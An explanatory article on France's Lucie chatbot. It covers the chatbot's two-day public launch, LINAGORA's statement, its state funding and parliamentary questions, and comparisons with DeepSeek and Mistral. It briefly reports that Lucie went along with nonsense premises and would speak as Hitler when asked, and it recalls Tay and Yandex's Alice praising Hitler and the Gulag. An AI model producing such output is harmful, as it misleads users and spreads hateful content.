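# Public and political reaction to the Lucie chatbot and France's sovereign AI ambitions

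## What Lucie was, and how it was launched and withdrawn

Lucie was a French chatbot. LINAGORA, an open-source software company, opened it to the public on Thursday 23 January 2025 and took it offline on Saturday 25 January, after users had shared many of its wrong answers on social media. Lucie had backing from France 2030, a state investment plan of about 54 billion euros that covers many industries besides AI, and President Macron was about to host the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February. People therefore quickly connected the failure of a small company's test site with France's AI ambitions.

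People used the name Lucie for a language model, a website and, more loosely, a research project. The model, Lucie-7B, has about 6.7 billion parameters (the numerical values that training adjusts). The website, lucie.chat, let anyone talk to the model for a few days in January, and was the only one of the three to close. The project, OpenLLM-France, is a two-year research effort that was to develop the model further, notably for education, with money from the public investment bank Bpifrance.

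### The company and the community

LINAGORA, founded in 2000, makes open-source software, whose code anyone may read, change and reuse. Its research director, Lorré (2025), wrote in *Lucie 7B* that it had 160 employees in six offices. The company markets itself as an alternative to the American technology giants, and has offered its office suite, Twake Workplace, to public bodies and businesses as a "sovereign" solution (LINAGORA, 2023).

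In June 2023 Michel-Marie Maudet, LINAGORA's co-founder and managing director, started OpenLLM-France, an open community of researchers and companies that wanted to build a French language model that was also open. Before a talk at FOSDEM, a free-software conference, in early 2024, LINAGORA counted more than 360 members. By March 2025 Lorré counted over 1,100 members on a chat server and 40 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. The GitHub figure is probably closer to the number who did the work.

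The community set itself a strict standard of openness. In his DebConf speaker profile, *Michel-Marie MAUDET*, Maudet asks for open code, including the training tools, and a licence that does not restrict the model's use. Slides from OpenLLM Europe (2024), the community's name after it widened its scope beyond France, add an open corpus, meaning public training texts. Most models that companies describe as open fall short of this standard because the companies publish little beyond the finished parameters. Hunter (2025), a LINAGORA researcher, told a French university audience that outsiders can adjust such models but inherit their biases, and can do research only on the last stages of training.

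In the model's technical paper, *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset*, Gouvert, Hunter and colleagues (2025) describe the community's aim of offsetting the dominance of English in the data behind most large models. They worried about culture as much as grammar. A model trained on little French has also seen little about French-speaking societies, so it will tend to answer questions about history, religion or cooking in ways that suit English speakers. They decided early on to train Lucie-7B on at least as much French as English. In the end each language supplied about a third of the data, and German, Spanish, Italian and computer code made up most of the rest.

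Lucie's developers also tried to keep copyrighted material to a minimum and to publish everything they used. After training had begun, they discovered copyrighted texts in one corpus, which made up well under one per cent of the total, and had to leave that corpus out of the published dataset. *LUCIE Unveiled* (OpenLLM Europe, 2025) still advertised a "100% open source" model. The European Open Source AI Index, which grades such claims, found that many of the datasets for the end-user versions were listed but some were not shared. The developers still disclosed far more than most do.

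Lucie was also widely described as "sovereign". Sovereign AI is AI that a country or region can build, run and control without depending on foreign suppliers. Gouvert and colleagues described the community's goal similarly, as reducing European dependence on American and Chinese companies. Advocates of open source often treat openness as a way to achieve sovereignty. The Open Source Initiative's *Open letter* on the subject, for instance, argues that closed systems create dependency and open ones create capacity.

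Openness and sovereignty are still separate ideas. A closed French model could be sovereign, and a French ministry could run an open American model on its own machines even if no one in France could have built it. Lucie-7B was only partly sovereign, since its design is almost the same as that of Llama 3.1, from the American company Meta, and it was trained on American chips in a French public supercomputer. Neither openness nor sovereignty makes a model's answers correct.

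### From a language model to a chatbot

To see what LINAGORA put online, it helps to know how developers make a chatbot.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage. The model processes an enormous quantity of text and learns to predict the next word or piece of a word. It picks up grammar and many facts, but it learns to continue a text, which is not quite the same as answering a question. Gouvert and colleagues gave the pretrained Lucie-7B a line naming Madrid as the capital of Spain, followed by a question about the capital of France. The model wrote "Paris", then continued the pattern with its own questions and correct answers about the capitals of Italy, Great Britain, Switzerland, Portugal and Algeria.

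The next step is instruction tuning, in which developers train the model on many examples of requests paired with suitable responses so that it learns to answer what a user types.

Alignment training usually follows. In a common form, people compare several answers to the same request and say which they prefer, and the developers then adjust the model to produce more answers like those. A model learns much of its tact and caution at this stage, including when to refuse.

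Lucie had completed the first stage and part of the second. Gouvert and colleagues released two instruction-tuned versions, which they called demonstrations of the underlying model. They did no alignment training because they lacked the time and staff to collect the data for it. They left that work to the funded OpenLLM-France project, which had only recently begun.

### How LINAGORA presented Lucie

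None of this was prominent in the publicity. LINAGORA introduced Lucie as a character in an announcement on 3 January 2025, almost three weeks before the site opened. The logo was a woman's face. Guy (2025) reported for CNN, in *French AI chatbot taken offline after wild answers led to online ridicule*, that the company said it was inspired by Marianne, the symbol of the French Republic, and the American actress Scarlett Johansson. The figure wore a blue, white and red shawl, "demonstrating her sovereign French personality".

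According to the technical paper, the name Lucie comes from the Latin word for light and was chosen because the team wanted to make every part of its process visible. Press reports traced it to Lucy, the fossil australopithecus from Ethiopia, and to Scarlett Johansson's character in Luc Besson's film *Lucy*, who acquires extraordinary mental powers.

Lucie's developers also made large promises. The Times of London, in an article reposted in Climateer Investing's *This Is Not The Way* (2025), quoted them as offering "trustworthiness, fairness and accountability". Lucie was meant to embody European values, promote cultural diversity and compete with ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini. LINAGORA's web page used similar language. On 27 January, two days after the closure, jtremesay (2025), in *LUCIE*, posted a link to the page on a French free-software forum under a title that described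 a truly open-source AI built on transparency, trust and efficiency.

Gouvert and colleagues, however, wrote that they had not set out to create "an all-purpose chat assistant in the style of ChatGPT". ChatGPT was reportedly hundreds of times larger than Lucie and had gone through several rounds of further training on large amounts of high-quality data that they did not have.

The paper is dated January 2025, with no day given, so the team may have written it after the mockery started, with the critics in mind. The facts in this passage do not depend on the date, because the model's size and the state of its training were settled before the site opened, and the people who built Lucie-7B knew both. The paper and the publicity can be reconciled if the publicity described what Lucie might one day become. But visitors to lucie.chat had no way of knowing that, since they had heard of a French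 rival to ChatGPT and found a site that worked like ChatGPT.

### Thursday to Saturday

The site opened on Thursday 23 January. LINAGORA meant it as a trial, and Le Bonbon's *“Lucie,” the French AI supported by the government, shut down* (2025) reports that it was planned to last one month. Users began posting Lucie's stranger answers on social media, and the jokes spread faster than any explanation of the site's purpose. One user remarked that Donald Trump and the United States had reason to worry. Another thought Lucie was worse than the earliest versions of ChatGPT.

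On Saturday 25 January, LINAGORA closed access to the site, calling the closure temporary, and published a statement that evening. The Times had reported the story by Sunday. On Monday the French press covered it widely, and the technology site 01net ran a headline about a catastrophic French AI closing in a shower of mockery (echarp, 2025, *Revue de presse de l’April pour la semaine 5 de l’année 2025*).

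Accounts differ on how long Lucie was online. Le Bonbon gives two days, as do written questions to the government from two members of the National Assembly, Sabatou's *Idéologisation de l'IA au détriment de la rationalité scientifique* and Tivoli's *Intelligence artificielle*. Others, such as dev.ua's *"Cow eggs" and math problems*, give three. Both counts fit the same events, since the site closed on a Saturday, two days after its Thursday launch, and was open on three calendar days.

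### The answers that spread

In its most famous answer, Lucie said that cow's eggs were "edible eggs produced by cows", also known as chicken's eggs, and recommended them as a healthy source of protein. It said the square root of a goat was one. Sugy (2025) reports in *Œufs de vache, erreurs de calcul*, an article for Le Figaro, that Lucie told a user the holes in a gruyère cheese weighed about 10 to 20 grams. According to The Times, Lucie agreed when someone suggested that Dougal, the dog from the children's programme *The Magic Roundabout*, had won the 2017 French presidential election. It also said Herod the Great had played an important role in developing the atomic bomb.

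Several of these were trick questions in which the user had included nonsense, and Lucie failed to object to it. That is a fault in an assistant, but a different one from answering a sincere question incorrectly.

The arithmetic was an honest question. Users asked for 5 × (3 + 2) and Lucie answered 17. The brackets mean that the addition comes first, so the sum is 5 × 5, which makes 25. Take the brackets away and the multiplication comes first:

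5 × 3 + 2 = 15 + 2 = 17

So 17 is the correct answer to the same calculation without the brackets. The match is unlikely to be pure chance, but it does not prove that the model skipped the brackets as a careless pupil would, since a language model predicts the text of an answer and need not apply the rules of arithmetic.

A more serious problem was that, according to Sugy, Lucie would speak as Adolf Hitler if a user asked nicely. This reflected its lack of alignment training rather than a gap in its knowledge. Models with that training usually decline such a request or handle it with some care.

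All these examples reached the press from users who were looking for something funny, and people do not share screenshots of correct answers. The examples show that Lucie could fail at very simple things, but not how often it did. Sabatou, who was otherwise harsh about the project, accepted that such mistakes are normal in an AI under test and that Lucie was no worse than its predecessors at the same stage.

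### LINAGORA's statement

In its statement of 25 January, which Sugy quotes at the greatest length, LINAGORA wrote that it wanted to avoid any needless controversy. It redefined Lucie as "an academic research project", still in its early stages, meant to show that generative AI could be developed as a digital commons, a resource that everybody may use. It said people had been talking to a "raw model" with minimal settings, in Le Bonbon's translation, and that its answers could contain bias and errors.

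This was a fair description of the model's condition, but it is harder to accept as a description of the whole project. The announcement of 3 January had not read like news of an academic experiment, and Gouvert and colleagues mention in passing that LINAGORA had already chosen a partner to supply computing for its "initial commercial deployments".

The company then conceded that the release had been premature. It had known that the instruction phase was only partly complete but had "wrongly" thought that it could put lucie.chat online anyway. This is the most important admission in the statement because it shows that the model's state did not surprise LINAGORA.

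LINAGORA opened the site partly to collect instruction data, the examples of requests and responses it needed for the next round of training. This fits what Gouvert and colleagues say about their shortage of data and people. A month of questions from the public would have been a useful and cheap source. But many of the visitors who were helping to build Lucie thought they were trying out a finished product.

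LINAGORA accepted the blame for that misunderstanding. It knew that Lucie's reasoning was unsatisfactory and should have told users about the limits to avoid raising expectations. 01net's summary of the defence as a plea of poor communication is too narrow, because the company had also called the release itself a mistake.

Lucie's data was mostly open, but about a third of it was in English, and the team was proudest of the balance between English and French. This contradicts the excuse in Sugy's account that Lucie was more limited than the big technology companies' English-speaking robots because it had access only to open data in French. Sugy is paraphrasing here, so the mistake may not be LINAGORA's.

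In the statement, the company also asked for respect for the researchers and engineers working on more trustworthy and transparent AI, and offered something like an apology: "We were carried away by our own enthusiasm." The original French sentence contains two grammatical errors, which Sugy took as a sign that the company had written it hastily.

After the closure, visitors to lucie.chat could only sign up to test Lucie at a later date. Maudet told CNN that the team would update the model and test a new version privately before reopening the site to the public.

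## State support for Lucie and the questions in parliament

The company LINAGORA led the work on the Lucie chatbot and, by its own account, decided to open lucie.chat. The French state helped with supercomputer time, a grant, and the labour of researchers in public laboratories. The computing time and the researchers' work clearly went into Lucie-7B, but it is less clear whether the grant did.

### Time on Jean Zay

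LINAGORA trained Lucie-7B on Jean Zay, a public supercomputer on the Saclay plateau, south of Paris. GENCI, a public body, provides the machine for French research, and IDRIS, a computing centre of the CNRS (the national research organisation), operates it. Gouvert and colleagues report that the main stage of pretraining used 512 H100 chips and about 500,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour). That is about six weeks with every chip running.

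LINAGORA had arranged to use Jean Zay before it had any money from Bpifrance. In the abstract of a 2024 talk, Maudet expected Lucie's training to take 200,000 hours on about 96 chips, and promised the model by June. He must have meant GPU-hours, since 200,000 actual hours is almost 23 years. Training began in late summer and took two and a half times as much computing as he had expected.

This support was in kind, so it does not appear anywhere as a sum of money. At an illustrative price of two euros per GPU-hour, it would have been worth a million euros, a substantial subsidy for a company of LINAGORA's size. But a grant of computing time does not make the result a government product. Researchers had already used Jean Zay to train CroissantLLM, a small French and English model, and Bloom, which more than 1,000 people from 60 countries worked on.

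### The grant from Bpifrance

The money came through France 2030. A secretariat under the prime minister steers the plan, and four public agencies, including Bpifrance, carry it out, mostly by publishing calls for projects and choosing among the applicants. The relevant call, from 2023, was for "digital commons for generative AI". LINAGORA echoed that title in its statement after the closure.

Cap Digital's *Appel à projets "Communs numériques pour l'intelligence artificielle générative"* (2023), a notice that helped applicants find partners, sets out the terms. A project could cost between 1 and 20 million euros and last one to two years. The state would pay 50 to 70 per cent of the cost of industrial research and 25 to 45 per cent for experimental development, which is closer to a finished product. By the end, the work had to reach level 6 to 8 on the standard nine-point technology readiness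 scale, roughly from a prototype that works in realistic conditions to a complete system. So Bpifrance wanted things that people could use, which is a little at odds with LINAGORA's description of Lucie as an academic research project.

The official announcement does not give the amount of Lucie's grant. In April 2024 the French government (2024) promised to name the winners of the call soon. The French government's *France 2030* (2024), a press release of 22 May, reports seven new winners without giving their names or the sums, although it lists the exact amount for each of nine university AI clusters, from 20 to 75 million euros. The project's website, OpenLLM France, mentions the funding from Bpifrance but not the amount.

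The terms of the call limit how much the state could have given the project. The largest budget allowed was 20 million euros, and the published rates would cover only part of it. Even the full 20 million would be less than 0.04 per cent of the 54 billion euros in France 2030, and about 0.8 per cent of the roughly 2.5 billion that the government said it was devoting to AI. The project's true share of either sum is probably much smaller.

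On the day of the government's release, Artefact's *Le consortium ARGIMI remporte l'appel à projet sur l'intelligence artificielle générative* (2024) announced that a consortium including Mistral AI, France's best-known AI developer, had won funding in the same call as Lucie's developers. Calling Lucie a state chatbot because of this grant would mean calling Mistral's project state AI too.

According to Hunter (2025), in *Construire des LLM de taille moyenne véritablement ouverts, centrés sur le français*, Bpifrance's funding for the OpenLLM-France project ran from September 2024 to August 2026. LINAGORA lists nine official partners. Besides itself, they are:

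- three companies or associations: Opsci.ai, Talkr and Class'Code, which works on computing education
- five public bodies: the CEA (the atomic energy commission, which also does research in computing), the computer science laboratories LORIA in Nancy and LIX near Paris, the CNRS's IDRIS, and the university Paris 1 Panthéon-Sorbonne

The project has another 12 associate partners. It has since produced a new family of models called Luciole (French for "firefly"), the largest of which has 23 billion parameters.

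### Researchers in public laboratories

Public researchers also worked on the model directly. The Lucie-7B paper lists eight authors, including two from LORIA and one from the CEA, and credits all three as contributors to the training. The other five worked at LINAGORA and include everyone credited as a principal contributor.

The CNRS helped mainly through IDRIS, whose engineers gave technical support on Jean Zay, though the CNRS is also one of LORIA's parent institutions. Le Bonbon was therefore right that LINAGORA had developed Lucie "in collaboration with the CNRS", but the phrase could easily suggest an equal partnership. Paris 1 is a partner in the funded project, but none of the paper's authors came from it.

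### Did the grant pay for the chatbot?

Gouvert and colleagues studied other models and ran trial experiments from the spring of 2024, officially launched pretraining in August, and did most of the training between September and December. Bpifrance's grant funding began in September, too late to have prompted the project. GENCI provided the computing for the main training.

The grant and the main training then overlapped for about four months. Gouvert and colleagues treat the grant as money for the next stage when they leave alignment training to the "recently begun" project, but in a footnote to that passage they also thank the Bpifrance project for its support, without saying what the support was. It may have covered some salaries during the autumn or work on the two instruction-tuned versions, or the thanks may be only the usual courtesy to a funder. It is also unclear whether any of the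 money went towards lucie.chat.

The most defensible description is that the state subsidised the model, mainly with computing time, and was paying for its further development when the website opened. Sugy accurately wrote in Le Figaro that Lucie was "now" a project with government funding. LINAGORA and its partners had not always distinguished the model's training from its further development. In an open-source conference programme, OpenLLM Europe advertised a single talk on Lucie's training, its future adaptation for teaching and the consortium's success in France 2030.

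### How Lucie came to look like a government chatbot

The Education Ministry did more than anyone to create this impression inside France. When lucie.chat opened, the ministry's X account for teachers of French language and literature, "éduscol Lettres", announced that the first version was open to the public and that Lucie "should be adapted for the world of education" during 2025.

Every part of that post was accurate. Gouvert and colleagues say they planned to adapt the model to education, and Sugy reports that work on education was a condition of the state's France 2030 funding. But a teacher who saw a ministry account promote the site, tried the chatbot and read its answer about cow's eggs could reasonably conclude that the ministry was about to give it to pupils. Sugy paraphrases the developers as saying that the ministry, despite promoting the site, was not yet a partner in the project.

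Foreign coverage simplified this further. Guy, writing for CNN, first described Lucie as "backed by the French government", and later as backed by Macron through a programme worth 54 billion euros in total. The technology site eWEEK used the same description in its headline, *AI Chatbot Backed by French Government Bids World "Au Revoir"* (Yadav, 2025), and Le Bonbon's English headline called Lucie "the French AI supported by the government".

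"Backed" is a fair word for a project with a public grant and half a million free GPU-hours. Guy also made it clear that the 54 billion covered a wide range of projects. But it was the only sum in the story, so a reader who wanted to know what Lucie had cost found only a figure thousands of times too large. The mention of Macron is similarly misleading, since France 2030 being his plan does not mean that he chose Lucie.

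A consortium proposed Lucie, and the state agreed to help pay for it. The government is ordering another chatbot itself, deciding what it wants and who will use it. In June 2026 Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu announced a further 655 million euros for AI, mainly for a single sovereign assistant for about a million public employees, according to The Next Web's *France to spend €655m on AI and a single chatbot*.

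### Tivoli's question about public money

On 4 February 2025, ten days after the site closed, the National Assembly published written questions about Lucie from two deputies of the Rassemblement National, Marine Le Pen's nationalist opposition party.

Tivoli, a deputy from the Alpes-Maritimes, addressed question 3723 to Clara Chappaz, the minister for AI and digital affairs. He named neither Lucie nor LINAGORA, but the details he gave make it clear that he meant Lucie. He called the project a waste of public money at a time of tight budgets and treated its failure as a sign that France was falling behind the United States and China. He asked Chappaz to review how the state selects and funds such projects, and asked whether it would end its partnerships with the company.

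The charge of waste does not hold up well on the facts of early 2025. Tivoli gave no figure for the public money at stake, and he described the site's closure as a withdrawal from the market when LINAGORA had taken down a free trial. The funded project was about five months into its two years and was meant to carry out the training that Lucie still lacked. The computing time had produced a model that anyone could still download after the site closed. Whether that was good value is a separate question. Gouvert and colleagues judged Lucie-7B closer to Meta's Llama 2, from 2023, than to the newer Llama 3, and found its mathematical reasoning weak. Those findings could support an argument that the state should not pay for models that start a generation behind. That argument concerns the purpose of the call, and the events at lucie.chat add little to it.

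His request for a review of the selection process was more reasonable. The government had announced winners of the call without saying who they were or what they would receive, so it was hard for anyone to judge whether it had chosen well. The launch also raised a fair question about supervision. LINAGORA led a publicly funded consortium and released an unfinished model to the public with too little warning, so a funder might well ask who had approved the release.

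Ending the partnership would have been a strange remedy, though. It would have saved the rest of the grant, but it would also have stopped the work most likely to fix the faults he complained about, and penalised the public laboratories along with the company.

### Sabatou's question about political bias

Sabatou, a deputy from the Oise, sent question 3770 to the minister for education, higher education and research. He complained more about political bias than about wrong answers, writing that Lucie lacked filters on sensitive historical subjects and had defended communist ideology and its totalitarian regimes. He said that programmers had written this bias into the code and that it did not come from the AI itself.

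He linked this to the institutions behind the project, naming France 2030, the CNRS and Paris 1, all of which did have a connection with it. He also accused the CNRS of ties to HelloQuitteX, a campaign that helped people leave X. He asked what the ministry would do about ideology in research and higher education generally, and how it would act on a November 2024 report on AI by parliament's office for science and technology.

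The claim about the code is easier to check for Lucie than for almost any commercial chatbot because Lucie's developers published so much. The code that programmers write to train a language model sets out how the computer should adjust the model's parameters as it processes text, and it does not contain a list of opinions. A model picks up its tendencies from the text, and Lucie-7B processed about three trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in pretraining.

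Some of that text certainly carried biases. Hunter lists old documents as a source of bias, and developers who want to avoid copyright problems rely heavily on them. But the collection was hardly left-wing. It included parliamentary debates, speeches by French presidents since 1974, and many written questions from members of parliament, the kind of document Sabatou was submitting.

Instruction tuning is another possible source, since it uses far fewer examples and directly affects how a model answers. The team trained the first chat version of Lucie, which it released alongside Lucie-7B and soon replaced, on four ready-made collections. One contained real users' conversations with ChatGPT, and another contained instructions that people had written and then translated into French using models from OpenAI, ChatGPT's maker. About 92 per cent of the replacement's 1.38 million examples were synthetic,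 meaning that other AI models had written them. Hunter warns that such data introduces biases of its own.

The replacement's training data also included 480 examples, about one in 2,900, that Lucie's developers had adapted to teach the model about itself. These come closest to the deliberately inserted message that Sabatou described, but they concern Lucie and OpenLLM, not communism. If Lucie did acquire a political leaning during instruction tuning, it more likely came from an American chatbot than from an activist at LINAGORA.

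A simpler explanation is that Lucie produced whatever users asked for. It would speak as Adolf Hitler, which is hard to reconcile with a left-wing programme. Without alignment training, a model trained on arguments for every kind of regime may well produce any of them. Sabatou's own remark about missing filters fits this explanation better than his theory about the code does.

Sabatou had a stronger case when he held people responsible. Developers choose the texts, filters and examples, and those choices can bias a model even if nobody intends it. But he quoted none of the exchanges he objected to. To show a left-wing bias, someone would have to ask Lucie matching, neutrally worded questions about left-wing and right-wing regimes many times and compare the answers.

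### What the government said

The Assembly's rules give ministers two months to answer a written question. Tivoli's question passed to the ministry for industry and energy, and the Assembly's page for it still showed no answer in May 2025. Sabatou's question passed to the ministry for higher education and research, and the page for that question showed no answer in November 2025, nine months after publication. Late replies are common in France, so the lack of answers does not necessarily mean that ministers were avoiding questions about Lucie.

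Ministers did speak about French AI in general during those weeks. Another Rassemblement National deputy, Lopez-Liguori (2025), raised the subject in the chamber around the time of the Paris summit. The government replied that France should not "flagellate" itself and should create "a true French and European model".

Chappaz visited LORIA on 17 January, six days before Lucie's launch, according to La Semaine's *Pourquoi la ministre Clara Chappaz était à Nancy ?* (2025). The newspaper presented this as a trip to meet people working on AI in the region, and the visit does not show that she endorsed the chatbot. On 18 March she gave the Assembly's foreign affairs committee a long account of French achievements in AI, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu Commission des affaires étrangères* (2025). She named Mistral AI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as France's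 champions. She did not mention Lucie in her opening statement.

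## Comparisons with DeepSeek and Mistral before the Paris summit

LINAGORA launched Lucie in an unlucky week. On Monday 20 January 2025, the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem step by step before it answers and that anyone could download. On Tuesday, President Trump announced Stargate, a plan by OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank to spend about 500 billion dollars over four years on American data centres. Lucie opened on Thursday and closed on Saturday. The following Monday, two weeks before the Paris summit, the French press covered the closure, and the American chipmaker Nvidia lost almost 600 billion dollars in market value as investors took alarm at DeepSeek's low costs.

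The timing was a coincidence. LINAGORA had introduced Lucie on 3 January, before either announcement, and a trial meant to last a month would have overlapped with the summit anyway. But journalists could still contrast America's money and China's clever model with a French chatbot that talked about cow's eggs.

### How the events became one story

The Register's *AI revoir, Lucie* opened by saying that while China was demonstrating how competitive open-source AI could be, "France has shown the opposite". After describing Lucie, Mezha.Media's *The French AI model Lucie worked for less than three days* (2025) reported that DeepSeek's R1 was as good at mathematics and programming as o1, then OpenAI's leading model. At eWEEK, Yadav called the closure "an embarrassing setback for France's AI ambitions". Guy ended the CNN report with Macron's preparations for the summit.

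The Times treated Lucie as a national project from the start. In the article that Climateer Investing reposted, the paper called Lucie "France's artificial intelligence chatbot" and quoted Laurent Alexandre, a French businessman and commentator, who called it a "national disgrace". Sugy wrote in Le Figaro that Lucie should have been a source of French pride.

In his question to the minister, Tivoli cited Stargate and DeepSeek together as signs of how far France and Europe had fallen behind. The two examples suggest nearly opposite conclusions about how much money AI requires, so citing both allows criticism of France in either case. If leading in AI takes Stargate's 500 billion dollars, nobody should have expected much from LINAGORA. But Tivoli praised DeepSeek for managing with weaker chips and less money, and on that view a small budget is no excuse.

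The Assembly's foreign affairs committee discussed the same events on 5 February, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 31* (2025). Its chair, Bruno Fuchs, mistakenly described DeepSeek's model as China's quick reply to Stargate, which Trump announced a day after DeepSeek released R1. Christelle D'Intorni, a deputy from the right-wing UDR, asked whether France could hope to attract investment on Stargate's scale.

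Sophia Chikirou, of the left-wing party La France insoumise, asked whether France already had projects like DeepSeek, such as Mistral. She also asked what had become of Bloom, the earlier open model trained on Jean Zay. Anne Bouverot, Macron's envoy for the summit, said that Bloom still existed. "No, I checked yesterday!" Chikirou replied. Bouverot explained that researchers could still download it from Hugging Face. Like Lucie-7B, Bloom was mainly for people who build things with models, but Chikirou seems to have been looking for something she could use herself.

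### Lucie-7B, R1 and Mistral's models

DeepSeek, Mistral and LINAGORA had different aims. The figures for R1 below come from DeepSeek's own technical reports. The pretraining, computing and cost figures are for V3, the model on which DeepSeek built R1.

| | Lucie-7B | DeepSeek R1 | Mistral's models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 6.7 billion | 671 billion, with 37 billion in use for any one token | From about 3 billion (Ministral 3B, 2024) to 141 billion, with 39 billion in use for any one token (Mixtral 8x22B, 2024); Mistral-7B (2023) has 7.3 billion |
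| Pretraining text | 3.1 trillion tokens | 14.8 trillion tokens | Undisclosed |
| Computing | About 500,000 GPU-hours | About 2.8 million GPU-hours | Undisclosed |
| Later training | Partial instruction tuning | Extensive training in reasoning, then alignment | Instruction tuning and, for the larger models, alignment |
| Budget | Free public computing and a grant of unpublished size | About 5.6 million dollars for the main training run | About a billion euros raised by mid-2024, for the whole company |
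| Purpose | A French and English base for research and, later, education | Difficult reasoning, and a public chatbot | Commercial products and a public chatbot |

DeepSeek's well-known cost figure of 5.6 million dollars leaves out earlier experiments, salaries and the purchase of the chips. In *A "DeepSeek Moment"?*, a memo for the French think tank IFRI, Pajot (2025) noted that doubts remained about the company's figures and judged its work a significant optimisation of existing technology rather than a revolution. Benoît Tabaka of Google France, a competitor of DeepSeek, told the foreign affairs committee that DeepSeek had probably understated its costs.

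Even if the figure is accurate, Lucie's main training would have cost less than a fifth of that amount at DeepSeek's assumed price of two dollars per GPU-hour.

DeepSeek did get far more out of its chips. A common rule of thumb estimates the work in a training run by multiplying the parameters in use by the number of tokens:

- Lucie-7B: 6.7 billion × 3.1 trillion ≈ 2.1 × 10²²
- DeepSeek-V3: 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 5.5 × 10²³

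DeepSeek did about 26 times as much computation as LINAGORA in fewer than six times as many GPU-hours. Each GPU-hour therefore yielded four to five times as much computation, even though Nvidia had slowed data transfer between DeepSeek's chips to comply with American export rules. DeepSeek was faster partly because it did much of its arithmetic at lower precision. These figures are rough, but the gap is too large to be explained by estimation error alone, and it is evidence that DeepSeek's engineers were well ahead of LINAGORA's.

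Lucie's small size is only a partial excuse. Alongside R1, DeepSeek released several smaller models that it had trained on R1's answers. These models, including one with about seven billion parameters, were good at mathematics. But DeepSeek started from models that Alibaba and Meta had already pretrained, whereas Lucie's developers wanted to do the pretraining themselves, on texts they could publish.

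That difference matters because The Register's contrast was about open-source AI. Julien Nocetti, an adviser at the French foreign ministry speaking for himself, told the committee that DeepSeek was not purely open source because it had not published all its data. Lucie-7B was more open than DeepSeek's R1. R1's success shows that a company can give away the parameters of an excellent model, but it does not help answer the harder question of whether anyone can build one that good from texts they are free to publish.

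### How Lucie compared with Mistral

Mistral is the more useful comparison for judging French AI. Three researchers who had worked at Google DeepMind and Meta founded it in 2023, and by early 2025 investors valued it at nearly 6 billion euros, according to TF1 Info's *Qu'est-ce que Mistral AI* (2025). Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, told the Financial Times in January that it had built nearly state-of-the-art models with a hundredth of its American competitors' computing power. This is the company's own claim, but it is much like the one that made DeepSeek famous, and Mensch made it in the same month that Lucie failed.

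Gouvert and colleagues ran their own tests of Lucie-7B against Mistral-7B, two of Meta's Llama models, Falcon-7B, the seven-billion-parameter version of Bloom and the much smaller CroissantLLM. The tests included school science questions, passages that needed the most plausible ending, and questions on French grammar and vocabulary.

Mistral-7B and Llama 3.1 clearly outperformed Lucie-7B in English. In the multilingual tests, Lucie-7B came close to both and beat them on some. It did better than Bloom and CroissantLLM on every test, while its results against Falcon-7B were mixed. Gouvert and colleagues therefore placed Lucie closer to Llama 2 than to Llama 3.

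Meta trained Llama 2 on about 2 trillion tokens, fewer than Lucie-7B was trained on, so a shortage of text cannot fully explain Lucie's scores. Lucie's developers suspected that the equal split between French and English had held back the English scores. The quality of the French text may also have mattered, since much of it came from scans of old documents, and software makes mistakes when reading those. Lucie's scores were still rising when training ended, so more training might have helped.

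The good multilingual results also warrant some caution. Many of the tests were translated from English, so they measure how well a model handles questions in French but provide little evidence of its knowledge of French culture, one of the main reasons for building Lucie.

These results are respectable for a team of eight with borrowed computing time, but not flattering. Mistral-7B, which was also French, was more than a year older than Lucie-7B. Someone who wanted a small model for work in English had little reason to choose Lucie unless they cared that its data was open.

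This suggests that LINAGORA and its partners lacked the data, staff and engineering experience to compete with ChatGPT as the publicity had promised. The state arguably should have given its computing time to a stronger team. But the failure of lucie.chat is almost no evidence about whether France can build good models, because Mistral had already built some. Mistral's success doesn't vindicate Lucie's approach either, since private investors paid for most of it and the company kept its training data secret.

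### The "French bashing" defence

Lucie's defenders objected to the tone of the coverage as well as the comparisons. An interview in Paris Match described the mockery as "French bashing", a phrase the French often use for their own habit of disparaging their country.

Other companies' chatbots had failed more alarmingly. Climateer Investing put The Times's article under a headline comparing Lucie with early efforts from Google, OpenAI and Microsoft, and recalled Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft took down in 2016 after users got it to praise Hitler in under 16 hours. The following year, Alice, a chatbot from the Russian company Yandex, spoke approvingly of the Gulag. It would have been unreasonable to conclude from Tay that Americans could not develop AI, and it was hardly more reasonable to conclude from Lucie that the French could not when Mistral was signing contracts.

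LINAGORA had encouraged people to see Lucie as a national symbol, though. It gave the character a tricolour shawl and named ChatGPT as a competitor, so it could hardly complain when people treated the failure as national too. Much of the criticism also addressed real faults, as LINAGORA admitted on the night it closed the site.

LINAGORA's founders, Alexandre Zapolsky and Michel-Marie Maudet, said in Libération on 22 February, four weeks after the closure, that there had been a computer attack. An attack could slow a website or force it offline, but it is a poor explanation for the answers people laughed at. Those resulted from the state of the model's training, as the company itself had said in January. If there was an attack, it probably added to the problems that weekend.

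Maudet also told RFI, the French international broadcaster, that the debate showed a demand for European technology. It did show interest, but many people went to lucie.chat to make it say something silly, and public attention is weak evidence of what organisations will pay for. Mistral's customers are better evidence of that demand.

### What France presented at the summit

On Sunday 9 February, the eve of the summit, Macron announced 109 billion euros of investment in AI over the coming years. Piquard reported in Le Monde (*IA : avec l’annonce de « 109 milliards d’euros d’investissements » privés*) that Macron called this France's equivalent of Stargate. The comparison is accurate when adjusted for population. France has about 68 million people and the United States about 340 million, so both investments come to roughly 1,500 euros or dollars per person.

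Both were also promises of private, not public, money. One of the French data centres was to be Mistral's, but Hub France IA (2025), an association that promotes French AI, complained in April that most of the data-centre money was foreign. A foreign-owned data centre near Paris brings jobs and computing power to France but does less for sovereignty, because the owner can still decide who uses it and at what price.

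Mistral did very well in the same fortnight. On 5 February it announced a partnership with France Travail, the public employment agency, and the next day it released a new version of its chatbot, Le Chat, with a mobile app. It had signed a deal with the news agency AFP in January. Sébastien Lecornu, then armed forces minister, had announced a deal between Mistral and the ministry's AI agency on 20 January, the day DeepSeek released R1. Macron called the company "an example of French genius". During the summit, *¿Qué es Mistral, el modelo de IA*, published by the Ecuadorian outlet Primicias, presented Mistral as France's counterpart to DeepSeek, as The Register had presented Lucie a fortnight earlier.

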